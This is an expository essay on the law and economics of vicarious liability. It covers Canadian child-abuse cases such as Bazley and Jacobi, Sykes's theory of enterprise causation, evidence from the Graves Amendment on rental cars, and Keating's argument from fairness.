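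Some invented figures show what the employer would be paying for. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, each with a 1 in 50,000 chance in any year of attacking someone at work over a purely private matter, and that the average award is $200,000. The expected cost is

5,000 × 1/50,000 × $200,000 = $20,000 a year,

or $4 for each employee. A bakery and a bank of the same size would pay the same amount. Neither could do much to reduce it by baking or banking differently, because it depends on their employees' marriages and grudges.

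McLachlin went a little too far when she claimed that liability for unrelated wrongs would deter nothing. An employer that had to pay for attacks by jealous husbands might post someone in the lounge, which would prevent some of them. Deterrence would then give a court some reason to impose liability even for unrelated wrongs, and only the argument from fairness explains why it should not.

Her other example is also doubtful. She wrote that an employer would not be liable for a security guard who commits arson for his own amusement. But the job may give the guard keys and time alone in the building at night, which an arsonist without the job would not have. Her reasons for holding a bank liable for a dishonest clerk seem to apply to the guard as well.

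### Three principles and five factors

McLachlin then laid down three principles for cases where an employee has deliberately done something unauthorised and precedent gives no clear answer. First, judges should openly decide whether the employer ought to be liable, instead of obscuring the question with debates about "scope of employment". Second, they should ask whether the wrong is closely enough related to what the employer authorised. It generally is if the wrong is significantly connected to a risk that the employer created or increased, even if the employer would have hated the act. Third, to judge whether the connection is sufficient, they may consider subsidiary factors suited to the kind of case. For intentional wrongs, she listed five factors and left the list open.

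- The opportunity that the enterprise gave the employee to abuse his power. A judge can use this to separate a job that merely brings someone into a building from one that gives him control of a client's account, or hours alone with a patient.
- How far the wrongful act may have furthered the employer's aims. McLachlin explained in a parenthesis that such acts are more likely to happen. A debt collector who threatens people may be good at collecting debts, so a firm that employs collectors should expect some threats.
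- How far the act was related to friction, confrontation or intimacy inherent in the enterprise. This factor covers wrongs that grow out of the emotional conditions of the work. Rutledge had made the point about tempers in a vegetable warehouse, and McLachlin extended it to closeness.
- The power that the employee held over the victim because of the job. Here the judge is looking for victims who submitted, or kept quiet, because of a position that the employer had created.
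- The vulnerability of potential victims to an abuse of that power. The word "potential" matters, because it directs the judge to the people whom the job puts within reach, before anything has happened, and away from how badly one victim suffered.

McLachlin added that the employment must materially increase the risk of the wrong. Simple causation is not enough, and neither is providing only a place or an opportunity for the wrong to occur.

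McLachlin described something like a scale of risk for sexual abuse. An employee who spends brief periods with children may pose little more risk than a stranger. The risk is greater if he spends long periods alone with a child, and greater still if he supervises bathing. It also rises if the employer puts him in a parent's position, because he may feel able to take advantage of the child, and the child may submit without effective complaint. Time and place mainly help the employer, because abuse on the premises during working hours is not enough by itself to show a connection to the job, while abuse elsewhere and after hours may well be unconnected to it. She based all of this on common sense and cited no rates of abuse in different jobs.

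She required a "strong connection" between the wrongful act and "what the employer was asking the employee to do", which she equated in a parenthesis with the risk created by the enterprise. But the assigned work and the risk differ. The Foundation asked Curry to bathe children, which created a risk that he would abuse them. A judge who looks for a connection with the assigned work will hold fewer employers liable than one who looks for a connection with the risk. The court did not have to choose between these approaches in *Bazley*.

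### The test applied to Curry

McLachlin dealt with the facts in a single paragraph, without going through her list of five factors. Four of them point strongly towards liability. Curry had an exceptional opportunity for abuse, since he was alone with young children at their most private moments, night after night. Intimacy was inherent in the enterprise, because the Foundation had undertaken to give the children the care they would have had at home. The Foundation also gave him a parent's authority over them. The children were vulnerable, because they were between six and twelve, emotionally troubled and living apart from their families.

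The abuse defeated the Foundation's aims, but the Foundation was still liable. McLachlin's reason for considering whether an act furthered the employer's aims suggests why. If it did, that is some evidence that the job made the act more likely, but a job can make an act more likely in other ways too. She found it hard to imagine a job with a greater risk of child sexual abuse, and added that later cases need not be as extreme for the employer to be liable.

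The Foundation also argued that the province should pay, because the province had placed Bazley in the Foundation's care. Bazley would never have met Curry without the placement order, but McLachlin held that the link between the order and the abuse was too remote. The province's role therefore shows that an act can be a cause of harm without materially increasing the risk of it. McLachlin also refused to exempt charities and other non-profit organisations as a class.

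### A youth club, the same day

On the same day, the same seven judges of the Supreme Court of Canada split four to three in a second child abuse case, *G.T.-J. et al. v. Griffiths et al* (1999), better known as *Jacobi v. Griffiths*. It concerned a non-profit Boys' and Girls' Club in Vernon, British Columbia. Its programme director, Griffiths, organised and supervised recreational activities, and the club expected him to build a rapport with the children. He sexually assaulted two of them, aged 13 and 11, who came from an unsettled home. All but one of the assaults took place away from the club and outside working hours.

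Justice Ian Binnie, for the majority, followed the order that *Bazley* prescribes, finding first that precedent did not support liability and then that the connection was too weak. The club's activities were public, so they gave Griffiths little opportunity until he subverted them. Several steps led from the club's programme to the assaults, and Binnie thought that none was an inevitable or natural outgrowth of the one before. According to a summary of both judgments by the law firm Emond Harnden, the majority also held that intimacy was neither a necessary nor a desirable part of Griffiths's role, and that the club had not conferred the power he used.

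McLachlin dissented, with Justices L'Heureux-Dubé and Bastarache. Comparing the two opinions in York University's *Vicarious Liability* (2023), the legal scholar Dan Priel explains that McLachlin gave the most weight to the unique chance the job gave Griffiths to befriend the children, and to the authority over them that he could exploit later. She therefore did not treat it as decisive that he invited them to his home and abused them there.

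Binnie and McLachlin could each find support in *Bazley*. McLachlin had written there that a wrong committed offsite and after hours may have nothing to do with the job, which supports Binnie. But she had also written that the risk grows as an employer encourages children to respect and obey an employee, which supports her dissent. Binnie gave more weight to what the club had asked Griffiths to do, and McLachlin to the risk the club created by putting him there.

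Binnie's chain of steps is the weaker part of his reasoning. Abuse was not an inevitable result of asking Curry to bathe children either, and the court had not required it to be. A material increase in risk may still leave the harm unlikely. Binnie's point about where the power came from is stronger. If Griffiths won the children's trust by ordinary friendliness, a neighbour could have done the same, and the club contributed little beyond the introduction. To answer this, the dissenters had to show that Griffiths's position made the trust much easier to win. The club expected him to build a rapport with the children, which gave the dissenters some support, but how much a job title adds to a child's trust is hard to prove either way.

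The majority also doubted that liability without fault achieves its aims when the employer is a non-profit organisation, and urged caution in such cases. The victims could still succeed if the club had itself been at fault, and the court sent the case back for a trial judge to decide that question.

Priel thinks the two opinions express different philosophies. Binnie's view, which is close to Salmond's, is that a court can attribute a wrong to the employer when it can see the wrong as part of the employee's job. Priel describes McLachlin's view as more functional, treating vicarious liability as a way to compensate victims through the party best placed to prevent the wrongs or spread their cost. This captures the tendency of her reasoning but omits the limit she places on liability. If compensation were the main aim, a court would have no reason to spare the employer of the jealous husband,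 whose victim needs the money just as much. McLachlin spared that employer because it had not created the risk.

### Who belongs to the enterprise?

Curry was plainly an employee, so the court in *Bazley* did not have to decide whose wrongs count. That question arose in *K.L.B. v. British Columbia* (2003), where the province had placed children with abusive foster parents. The children's claim was very strong under *Bazley*'s five factors, since foster parents have as much intimacy with children, and as much power over them, as Curry had. McLachlin, by then Chief Justice, nevertheless held that the province was not vicariously liable. Foster parents run their households independently from day to day, and she did not regard them as acting on the government's behalf. She reasoned from *Bazley*'s two aims that it is less fair to hold a government liable for people who are not working on its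 account, and that liability deters less when the government cannot supervise them closely.

Since then a claimant has had to show that the relationship between the wrongdoer and the defendant is close enough. The claimant must also show that the wrong is sufficiently connected to the wrongdoer's assigned tasks to count, in the law firm Slater Vecchio's words, as "the materialization of the risks created by the enterprise". The close relationship requirement depends on more than risk, as the province had exposed the children to a danger deliberately and for good reasons.

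Vicarious liability does not require ordinary employment. In *John Doe v. Bennett* (2004), a Roman Catholic priest in Newfoundland had abused boys in his parishes over many years. The court held the diocese's legal corporation vicariously liable, as well as liable for its own negligence. The relationship was close enough because the bishop assigned Bennett to his parishes and had authority over him. Bennett's office also gave him enormous power in isolated and devout communities, along with the trust that Griffiths had largely had to win for himself. The Newfoundland Court of Appeal later went further in a case about Mount Cashel, an orphanage where members of a religious order had abused four boys. According to Mondaq's *The Evolution Of Vicarious Liability In Sexual Abuse Cases*, it held the Archdiocese of St. John's vicariously liable, and the Supreme Court refused permission to appeal.

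Police officers raise a similar difficulty. In the New Brunswick Court of Appeal's *Hayes v. The City of Saint John* (2023), the wrongdoer was Kenneth Estabrooks, a city policeman from 1953 to 1975. He lured children into his patrol car and abused them while in uniform, with his gun within reach. By 2013 there were 79 known living victims. The trial judge held that a police officer holds an independent public office and so could not be the city's employee. He also thought the connection between the city and the abuse was too weak to make the city liable.

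The appeal court reversed the trial judge on both points. The city had promoted Estabrooks four times, disciplined him twice and decided his grievances, and its collective agreements with the police union named it as the employer. Victims had also connected the abuse to his job, testifying that they got into the car, obeyed him and did not promptly report the abuse because he was a policeman. The trial judge had reasoned that the city did not authorise or encourage the abuse, but neither did the Children's Foundation, and under *Bazley* the employer's wishes do not decide liability.

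The court left in place an older rule that a city is not vicariously liable for how its officers exercise legal powers of their own, such as arrest and search. The combination is strange from the standpoint of enterprise risk, because wrongful arrests are at least as characteristic of policing as sexual abuse in a patrol car.

### A dormitory supervisor and a baker

In 2005 the Supreme Court decided two cases about Indian residential schools, the church-run boarding schools to which Canada sent Indigenous children. In *Blackwater v. Plint* the abuser was a dormitory supervisor, a position much like Curry's. The court held both the federal government and the United Church vicariously liable because they had run the school together. According to vLex's *Vicarious Liability Update*, the court also reaffirmed that non-profit organizations have no special protection.

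In *E.B. v. Order of the Oblates of Mary Immaculate*, a baker who also drove the school's boat and did odd jobs lived on the premises and abused a pupil repeatedly over several years. If liability depends on the risk created by the enterprise, the pupil had a powerful claim. The school had taken children away from their families and surrounded them with adults, and the baker would not have lived among them otherwise. Binnie, writing for the majority, held that the religious order running the school was not vicariously liable. In a passage quoted by Priel, he insisted that judges must look at "the job-created power and the nature of an employee's duties". The school had not given its baker any particular power over the children. Justice Abella dissented because, in her view, it had placed all the adults there in authority over the children.

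The two cases show what courts compare when they apply the strong connection test after 2005. The school was dangerous for children whichever employee one considers, but the majority asked how much more dangerous the baker's own duties had made him. One objection is that the Oblates could not have run the school without bakers and boatmen, and an organisation that gathers vulnerable children in an isolated place might reasonably answer for everyone it brings to live with them. Under Binnie's reasoning, the children bear the risk that comes from the institution as a whole rather than from any one job.

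McLachlin joined Binnie's opinion, which Priel reads as a victory for the narrower approach, presented as agreement. The opinion did not end the dispute, because *Bazley* is still widely cited, with roughly twice as many citations as *Jacobi* on a free database of Canadian judgments.

Priel's example of the wider approach is *Insurance Corporation of British Columbia v. Ari*, which the province's Court of Appeal decided without mentioning *Jacobi*. A claims adjuster at the public motor insurer looked up customers' private information and sold it. The court held the insurer vicariously liable, partly because the insurer was best placed to absorb the loss. Priel thinks this would have been harder to justify on the majority's view in *Jacobi*. That may be true of the court's reasoning, but the result can be justified without it. The adjuster's power over the customers' information came entirely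 from her job, which included searching the database, just as a bank clerk's job includes handling money. *Bazley* gives embezzlement as an example of a wrong that depends on custody.

### Abuse by teachers after hours

Cases of teachers who abuse pupils away from school fall between Curry and Griffiths, and trial judges have decided them differently. The same Mondaq article describes a case about Williamson, a teacher and band leader, in which some of the assaults took place on drives home after band rehearsals or a school trip. The judge found that all the abuse was connected with his job. Driving a pupil home from a rehearsal is a natural extension of running a school band, so the job explains why the two were alone in the car.

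*H.N. v. School District No. 61* reached the opposite result. According to Mondaq's *BC Court Determines School Board Not Vicariously Liable For Off-School Sexual Abuse*, the plaintiff visited the home of a man named Redgate, whose sexual advances intensified over the visits and continued until the plaintiff was 15 or 16. Redgate died during the proceedings, and the judge held his estate liable but not the school district. The judge applied *Bazley* and *Jacobi* together and required a strong connection between the abuse and the duties the district had actually imposed. Sutton (2025), in *"Mere Opportunity" Is Not Sufficient To Ground A Finding Of Vicarious Liability*, reports that the British Columbia Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

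Under these two cases, a school is likely to be liable for abuse during contact that its activities require or naturally lead to, wherever that contact takes place. It is less likely to be liable for abuse in a private relationship that began at school and continued at the teacher's home. But the teacher's standing may persuade a child and the child's parents that a visit to his home is safe. The school has then contributed to the risk, even though it never asked him to invite anyone. Since *Jacobi*, Canadian judges have had two respectable ways of deciding whether that contribution is enough to make the school liable.

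## Does making the enterprise pay reduce harm?

Judge Friendly doubted in *Bushey* that liability would make employers more careful, and Justice McLachlin expected in *Bazley* that it would, but neither had evidence. Economists and lawyers have worked out when liability should make employers more careful, and their answer depends partly on how much money the worker has, a factor neither judge emphasized on this question.

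Much of this work goes back to Guido Calabresi, whose reasoning Friendly borrowed. Geistfeld (2024), in *Risk Distribution and the Law of Torts*, recounts that Calabresi found in 1961 that lawyers could use "risk distribution" to mean the effect of liability on how society uses scarce resources, the spreading of losses over many people, or a more desirable distribution of burdens. Conventional economic analysis combines the effect on resources with loss spreading and usually leaves the question of distribution to others.

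In 1965 Calabresi observed that virtually all societies permit activities that are certain to cause some accidents, because they value the activities. He proposed liability without fault, under which the market price of a risky activity would reflect the cost of its accidents. Criminal and similar penalties would deter particular acts that were simply useless. Economists call the pricing part of this scheme loss internalisation. It makes the people who run an activity pay the costs it imposes on others, so that they take those costs into account.

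### A firm that loses money for everyone else

Suppose that a delivery firm has one van and one driver, and count everything in thousands of pounds a year. The firm earns 100 and spends 90 on wages, fuel and the van, leaving its owner a profit of 10. But there is a 1.5 per cent chance each year that the driver will carelessly injure someone, at a cost of 1,000. The expected harm is

0.015 × 1,000 = 15.

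If the injured bear the cost of their injuries, the owner makes 10 and the public loses 15, so the firm leaves society 5 worse off.

Now make the firm liable. Its expected profit of 10 becomes an expected loss of 5, and the owner must either close or find a safer way of working. Let the safer way be a slower delivery schedule, which costs 3 and cuts the chance of an injury to 0.5 per cent. Expected harm falls to 5, and the firm's surplus is

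100 − 90 − 3 − 5 = 2.

The firm stays open, pays for its accidents and still makes a small profit.

The slower schedule changes the firm's level of care. Closing would change its activity level, meaning how much of the work it does. A negligence rule can also get the firm to adopt the schedule, since a court would think it careless not to spend 3 to prevent 10 of harm. But a careful firm owes nothing under that rule for the remaining 5. Suppose the owner could add a second round in the country, with the same costs and risks but revenue of only 96. Under negligence the round earns the owner about 96 − 93 = 3, so the owner runs it, although society loses 2 once the injuries are counted. A vicariously liable owner would bear that loss and so would not run it. Courts could in theory treat running too many vans as a kind of carelessness, but Sykes thinks they can make such judgments only in exceptional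 cases.

### The driver who owns 50

The driver is liable for his own carelessness, so the law could leave the victim to sue him. Sykes compares that rule with vicarious liability, starting from Ronald Coase's point about bargaining. If the driver could pay any judgment, and he and the firm could bargain cheaply, it would not matter which of them the law held liable. A driver facing an expected 15 a year in damages would ask for 15 more in wages, or ask the firm to cover him. The firm would bear the cost either way, so the owner would adopt the slower schedule.

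A real driver may own only 50. He cannot lose more than that, so his expected liability is

0.015 × 50 = 0.75,

and he will ask for little more than that in extra wages. The slower schedule would save him 0.5 a year and cost the firm 3, so neither of them wants it. Nor will the firm agree to cover him. To protect the driver's 50 it would have to promise the victim the full 1,000, because the first 950 would go to pay the part of the judgment that the driver could never have paid. The firm would be spending 15 to relieve him of 0.75. Sykes adds that leaving liability on workers may even lead employers to seek out people with no assets for dangerous jobs.

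The bargaining objection to vicarious liability therefore holds only where workers can pay and agreements cost little to make. Kraakman's *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (1998) finds the main economic writers agreed that the case for vicarious liability grows stronger as likely damages rise above the worker's assets.

Bargaining can matter on the victim's side too. When customers know how often a firm's staff injure people, they will pay less for its services, so the firm bears the cost without any lawsuit. Sykes accepts this for fully informed customers but rejects it for uninformed ones. Polinsky and Shavell (2010) similarly think that liability for defective products may add little to safety where sales and regulation already give manufacturers reason to make safe products, and they cite supporting empirical studies of several widely sold products. Pedestrians, though, pay the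 delivery firm nothing, so they cannot respond to its injury rate by paying less.

### What an employer can do about it

Liability improves care only if the employer can influence its workers. This is easiest when it can see what they do. Sykes's example is a barricade around an excavation, which an employer can order and then check at a glance. Where it can't watch, it can still make pay, promotion and continued employment depend on a clean record. A driver may fear dismissal more than a court judgment, because he could lose years of future earnings rather than only what he owns now.

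When an employer cannot observe a worker who does not plan to stay, it can only threaten to sue the worker to recover whatever it has had to pay. The limited evidence Sykes found suggests that employers rarely do so. Vicarious liability could make these workers less careful, because a driver who once feared losing his 50 now expects the firm to pay.

Friendly had screening in mind, which is one of the weaker tools. Kraakman lists others. A firm may know more than its workers about where accidents come from, and may be able to reorganise the work. An injured outsider often can't tell which employee was at fault, but the firm may find out, and if it can't, it can train everyone. In *Bushey*, no screening would have caught Lane, but the Coast Guard could have considered lodging its crew somewhere other than a ship in a working drydock. McLachlin hoped liability would encourage this kind of change.

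### Who can bear the loss

Employers also tend to be better able than their workers to absorb losses, for several reasons Sykes gives in *The Economics of Vicarious Liability* (1984). They are usually richer, so a given loss worries them less. An employer with many workers doing similar jobs can predict its losses fairly well, like the company whose million trips a year led to about five injuries. Shareholders divide the loss among themselves, and most hold other investments. One insurance policy for the whole firm also costs less to administer than a policy for each worker. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Calabresi discussed using enterprise liability to spread losses through private insurance.

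The employer is not always better able to bear the loss. A railway passenger is in a sense employing the railway, but nobody would want to shift its losses to him. Many injured people already have insurance, and Sykes thinks a public fund for road victims would probably spread losses better than lawsuits, which are expensive. A worker has no need to insure against liability for deliberate wrongs, since he can avoid it by not hitting anyone, but his potential victims still face a risk.

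Loss spreading alone sets no limit on which harms a large firm should pay for, but Calabresi's concern with resource allocation does. Calabresi wrote in 1961, in a passage Sykes quotes, that this concern "militates strongly" against charging an enterprise with costs "not closely associated with it".

### Sykes's definition

The delivery firm shows why. It has adopted the slower schedule and has a surplus of 2. Suppose the courts also charge it for accidents its driver has in his own car at weekends, with a 1 per cent chance each year of a loss of 1,000. That adds an expected 10, and

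2 − 10 = −8.

The driver might accept slightly lower wages for the cover, but with assets of 50 he would give up only about 0.5. The firm closes, customers lose a service worth 2 more than its full cost, and the driver still has accidents at weekends. McLachlin objected that making an employer an involuntary insurer was unfair. As this example shows, it can also be wasteful.

Sykes uses the concept of enterprise causation to identify which harms belong to the firm. He defines a wrong as "an injurious act that leads to liability of a given magnitude". An enterprise "fully causes" an employee's wrong if dissolving the enterprise and leaving the employee unemployed would "reduce the probability of the wrong to zero". It "partially causes" the wrong if the probability would fall but not to zero, and does not cause it if the probability would not fall at all.

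A service station fully causes its mechanic's botched repair, because without the job he would not be repairing customers' cars. If the same man beats his wife just as often when employed as when unemployed, the service station has caused none of the beatings. If a stressful job makes him more violent at home, the job has partially caused them. His motive is personal in either case, which matters under the motive test but not under the causation test.

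The comparison with unemployment looks artificial, since a mechanic who loses one job will probably find another. Sykes defends it with an example about two American retailers, Sears and Wards. A man has a 0.1 chance of doing $10,000 of harm when unemployed and a 0.2 chance when he works for either company. Employing him therefore adds

(0.2 − 0.1) × $10,000 = $1,000

to the expected harm. If a court compared Sears with Wards, it would find no difference and charge neither company, and both would employ too many such people. Measured against unemployment, each pays the $1,000 that its use of his labour adds.

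Employment can also prevent harm, since some people do more harm when they are out of work, but employers are not paid for this benefit. Sykes mentions this as a possible reason to hold back from vicarious liability in some cases, because liability raises the cost of employing people.

### From the definition to the scope of employment

Sykes turns the definition into a rule for drivers on personal errands. The employer should be liable for an accident only if the errand probably would not have happened without the job, or if the job substantially increased the chance of an accident for some other reason. A salesman who crosses the country on business and goes sightseeing meets the first condition. A salesman who crashes because his employer sent him to a city whose streets he doesn't know meets the second. An employee who stops to buy groceries meets neither if he would otherwise have driven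 out for them that evening.

On Sykes's view, courts were wrong to focus on how far a driver had strayed from his route, because a long sightseeing detour can be a product of the job while a brief stop at a shop may not be. Sykes also thinks that holding employers liable for every short errand could cause more accidents, because employers would forbid errands on company time and workers would make separate trips instead. Young B. Smith would have held an employer liable for a chauffeur's private excursion because such excursions are probable. On Sykes's test, a court would also have to ask whether the chauffeur would have made the same trip in his own car. According to Sharkey's *Institutional Liability for Employees’ Intentional Torts* (2018), a federal appeal court used Sykes's wording in a railway case the year his article appeared.

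Sykes would hold an employer liable for a deliberate wrong when the job largely caused it and liability would not weaken the worker's own reasons to behave. He approves of a decision that let a jury hold a trucking company liable for a deliveryman who raped a customer, because his job had got him into her home. He says the result is efficient if one assumes that the job considerably raised the probability of the rape, but he does not estimate that probability.

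Sykes reads Friendly's opinion in *Bushey* as resting implicitly on the same idea. His definition explains at least one of Friendly's exceptions rather well. Friendly would not have held the government liable if a sailor had met his wife's lover on the drydock and shot him. Sykes's definition of a wrong ignores where it happens and who the victim is, so the question is whether the Coast Guard made the sailor more likely to shoot somebody. It did not if he would eventually have found and shot the man elsewhere.

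### When the job only raises the odds

Partial causation is harder to deal with, because a court usually cannot tell which wrongs the job caused. Suppose a delivery driver has a 1 per cent chance a year of seriously assaulting someone when he is out of work and a 1.5 per cent chance when he has a stressful round, and that an assault costs 1,000. Suppose also that the firm can change this only by not employing him. The job adds 0.5 percentage points to the risk, or 5 a year in expected harm, but a vicariously liable firm would expect to pay 15, because it would pay for all the assaults.

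Suppose a firm's expected awards for assaults total 15, and the job accounts for a third of the assaults, or 5 of that total. A firm with a profit of 7 before paying any awards is worth keeping, because 7 − 5 = 2, but full liability would close it, because 7 − 15 = −8. With no liability, a firm with a profit of 3 would stay open even though it costs society 2. The efficient rule is to make the firm pay a third of each award, so that its expected bill is 5.

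Vicarious liability is normally all or nothing. Sykes concedes that working out the right share may be infeasible, and that courts can then only choose the smaller mistake. The larger the job's contribution, the more likely it is that full liability will be the smaller mistake. He would make this choice for whole classes of cases instead of one at a time. McLachlin's requirement of a material increase in risk looks like a rough version of this threshold, although she reached it mainly by asking what was fair. Neither approach gives a figure for how large the increase must be, and on Sykes's reasoning there can be no single figure, because the answer also depends on how much good the firms do.

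An employer could sometimes have easily prevented a wrong it did not cause. In the *Bazley* example, a guard might have stopped the jealous husband in the staff lounge. Sykes would hold the employer liable in such cases only if it negligently failed to use a cheap and effective precaution. This gives the employer a reason to take the precaution without making it pay for attacks that no sensible precaution would prevent. He criticises the American rule on these cases for requiring that the employee be on the employer's premises or using its property. An officer drinking in the same bar as a rowdy sailor might calm him down quite easily, but under that rule the employer would escape liability if the officer did nothing.

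### Victims who could have acted

Coase pointed out that injuries are a cost of the victim's activity as well as the injurer's. Courts can reduce or refuse damages when a victim was careless, but this does not affect how much a careful victim engages in a risky activity. If the firm pays for every accident, pedestrians have no financial reason to walk less on busy roads, and if it pays for none, it has no financial reason to drive less. No conventional liability rule can make both sides bear the full cost. Sykes concludes that courts must place it on the side whose behaviour matters more.

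For road accidents he thinks that choice is fairly easy. Businesses look at overall profit and respond to a regular cost, whereas hardly anyone decides whether to walk to the shops by estimating the chance of an uncompensated injury. This reply is weaker when the victim is also a business. The drydock owners in *Bushey* could have fitted locks to their valves, and they had accountants and insurers too. Sykes cites the case with approval but does not discuss the locks. By his own reasoning, the case for making the Coast Guard pay depended on whether it or the yard could have reduced the risk more cheaply, and the unlocked valves suggest that the yard could have.

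### Wrongs that nobody finds out about

In 1994 the American legal scholar Jennifer Arlen pointed out that strict liability can discourage firms from looking for wrongdoing. In Kraakman's account of her reasoning, monitoring deters some staff from wrongdoing, which reduces what the firm has to pay. But it also uncovers wrongs that would have stayed hidden, and the firm has to pay for those. If the second effect is larger, the firm is better off not monitoring.

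Suppose that employees of an investment firm commit ten frauds a year, each costing a client 100, and that clients discover one fraud in five. A vicariously liable firm expects to pay

10 × 0.2 × 100 = 200.

An audit system costing 50 would reduce the frauds to four, but would expose nine-tenths of those. The firm would then pay

4 × 0.9 × 100 = 360,

plus 50 for the audits, or 410 in all. The audits would save clients 600 and cost the firm 210, so a firm that cared only about profit would not carry them out.

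A firm may threaten to investigate every suspicion of fraud, but once a fraud has happened, an investigation only adds to the firm's liability. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) point out that employees who realise this have less reason to take the threat seriously.

The objection is weak in the delivery firm's case, because a pedestrian with a broken leg knows that he has been hit. It is much stronger for fraud, and for abuse in institutions such as children's homes, where victims may say nothing for years. An organisation that pays for every case that emerges has a financial reason not to look hard for others, though its reputation and the criminal law may give it reasons to do so.

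One remedy is a negligence rule under which a firm that monitors properly owes nothing. But the firm would then have no reason to reduce its activity, or to make improvements that no court would think to require. Arlen and Kraakman prefer mixed rules, including one that keeps strict liability but lowers the penalty for firms that monitor, to offset the added liability for wrongs they expose. In the example, a charge of about 22 for each fraud would be low enough, because the audited firm would pay roughly 80 in damages and 50 for audits, less than the 200 it pays now. Arlen was writing about corporate crime, and the rule works better for fines than for damages. A court can reduce a fine without hurting anyone, but a client who has lost 100 still needs the full amount.

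Sharkey uses a different problem of detection to support strict liability, arguing that it deters better than suing the employer for its own negligence when the employer's lapses are likely to go undetected. A child in a home may be able to say who abused him, but he is unlikely to know whether anyone checked the man's references or ignored an earlier complaint, and strict liability doesn't require him to. Both arguments can apply to the same institution, and which matters more depends on whether the wrong or the employer's failure to prevent it is harder to uncover. Sharkey also accepts that when an employer could not reasonably have prevented a deliberate wrong, strict liability has no deterrent benefit and only creates expensive lawsuits.

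Firms can also avoid liability by using contractors instead of employees. Arlen and MacLeod (2005), in *Beyond Master-Servant*, argue that vicarious liability encourages organisations to use independent contractors who cannot pay judgments. If the delivery firm rehires its driver as a contractor, it will usually no longer be liable for his accidents. He still owns only 50, so the expected liability in the whole business falls back to about 0.75.

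The argument about activity levels does not apply well to the defendants in the two leading cases. Neither the Coast Guard nor the Children's Foundation sold its services, so higher costs would not raise a price and drive customers away. According to Kraakman, Kramer and Sykes (1987) argue that nobody can say whether charging such bodies for their accidents will lead them to do too much or too little of their work. They suggest that a negligence rule might suit cities and similar bodies better. A children's home that has to pay large damages may close, and the children it would have cared for may end up somewhere worse.

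### Evidence on accident rates

These arguments rest on reasoning about incentives, but there is some evidence from workplace safety that employers respond to the cost of injuries. The encyclopedia article *Occupational Safety and Health Regulation* concludes from existing studies that higher wages for risky jobs, compensation payments and regulation each lead employers to invest in precautions. It is therefore plausible that employers would also respond to the cost of injuring strangers. But workers can ask for higher wages or leave, and regulators inspect workplaces, so the effect of vicarious liability alone might be smaller.

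Vehicle rental in the United States offers a more direct test. A few states held rental companies liable for their customers' careless driving simply because the companies owned the cars. On 10 August 2005, the Graves Amendment abolished this liability nationally with immediate effect. Companies remained liable for their own negligence, for example in maintaining a vehicle or in choosing whom to rent to. The trade magazine Auto Rental News listed New York, Connecticut, Iowa, Florida and Rhode Island as states whose rules the Amendment apparently overrode.

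The figures on what vicarious liability cost car rental companies come mostly from the industry. Auto Rental News (2005) put the cost at more than $100 million a year in settlements and jury awards. *NHTSA Oversight* (James 2010), testimony to a Senate subcommittee on behalf of rental companies and their allies, puts the national rental fleet at 1.6 million cars in 2009. That works out to roughly $60 a car each year, although the cost per car would have been much higher in the few states that imposed the liability.

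James argued that a rental company cannot control where or how a customer drives, so holding the company liable cannot make the customer drive more safely. He attached a letter from Sharon Faulkner, who had owned a small rental company in Albany. She rented a car to a woman who lent it to her son, who hit a pedestrian in New York City. Faulkner was sued and decided to sell the business. She wrote that over 300 rental companies closed in New York while the state imposed this kind of liability.

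If liability caused those closures, it did change activity levels, as the theory predicts. But the letter does not show how many companies closed over the same period in states without the rule, whether New Yorkers rented fewer cars afterwards or went to larger companies, or whether there were fewer accidents. Since Congress changed the law, victims, their insurers and public services have borne more of the losses. James assured the senators that states could still require insurance on rented vehicles. Duane Morris' *New York Court of Appeals Holds Graves Amendment Preempts State Primary Insurance* (2026) reports that New York's highest court held in April 2026 that the Amendment overrides a state statute to the extent that courts had read it to require rental companies to provide primary liability cover for renters.

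A researcher could compare crashes per rental car in the five states with crashes elsewhere, before and after August 2005. A limited search found no such study, and no other study measuring whether vicarious liability changes accident rates. Even a careful comparison would be only a partial guide to how liability affects employers. A rental company can refuse a customer or charge him more, but it cannot train him, give him a slower schedule or pass him over for promotion, so liability might well do more to reduce accidents by employees than by rental customers.

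## Is it fair to charge an enterprise that took reasonable care?

Even if vicarious liability prevented no accidents, somebody would have to bear their cost, and often both the employer and the victim would be blameless. In *Bushey*, Judge Friendly decided who should bear it by appealing to a "deeply rooted sentiment" that a business should answer for its characteristic accidents. Other American judges reason similarly. James Henderson studied the policy reasons judges gave in product liability cases and found that they appealed to fairness more often than to efficiency, but had more trouble explaining why fairness supported the result. Keating (1997), in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*, reports this finding and tries to supply the missing explanation.

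### Pipes that nobody dug up

One of Keating's main examples is *Lubin v. Iowa City* (1964). The city's waterworks left its underground pipes in place, uninspected, until they broke. When one broke and the water damaged the plaintiff's property, the court made the city pay. It reasoned that the water consumers were saving money on inspection and maintenance, so they should bear the loss rather than one unlucky owner.

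Keating doubts that anyone could call the waterworks careless. Pipes rarely break, the damage is fairly modest, and digging up streets to look at them is expensive and disruptive. Some invented figures show why he thinks the city should pay anyway. Suppose it supplies 30,000 households, inspections would cost $1.5 million a year, and without them ten pipes burst each year and do $6,000 of damage apiece. Leaving the pipes alone saves each household

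$1,500,000 / 30,000 = $50 a year,

and sharing out the damage would cost each of them

10 × $6,000 / 30,000 = $2 a year.

If the city owes nothing, 29,990 households keep the whole $50 and ten lose $5,950 each. If the city pays and adds the cost to its bills, every household is $48 better off. The ten flooded households were customers and shared in the savings, but their share was tiny compared with their loss.

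Keating would share such costs only among those who profit from the activity, a limit that ordinary insurance lacks. A rich bank unconnected to the water supply could also absorb the damage, but it gained nothing from the uninspected pipes.

In *Reasonableness and Risk*, a reply to critics, Keating (2025) argues that charging an enterprise that took reasonable care is fair to the enterprise too. People who act for their own advantage and expect to keep the gains can hardly complain about bearing the losses. The Coast Guard grants shore leave partly for its own benefit, and if the leave does more harm than it is worth, the Coast Guard has reason to reconsider granting it. The reply restates an argument that Keating also made in his 2022 book of the same title.

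A few judges and commentators have gone further and suggested that a large enterprise injures people more or less deliberately, because it knows some injuries will follow. Keating rejects this. The National Safety Council estimated that 636 people would die on American roads over the Fourth of July holiday in 1995, and 631 did, but nobody thinks the country intended those deaths by letting people drive. He gives more weight to control over the risk. The waterworks alone decided when to replace its pipes, and the drydock company had no authority over the Coast Guard's sailors.

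### The man with the stick

In *Brown v. Kendall* (1850), a man trying to break up a dogfight raised his stick behind him and hit someone. Keating thinks it would be no fairer to make such a man pay if he was careful. The accident was as unpredictable for him as for the victim, and he had nobody to share the cost with, so strict liability would only have moved the loss from one unlucky person to another.

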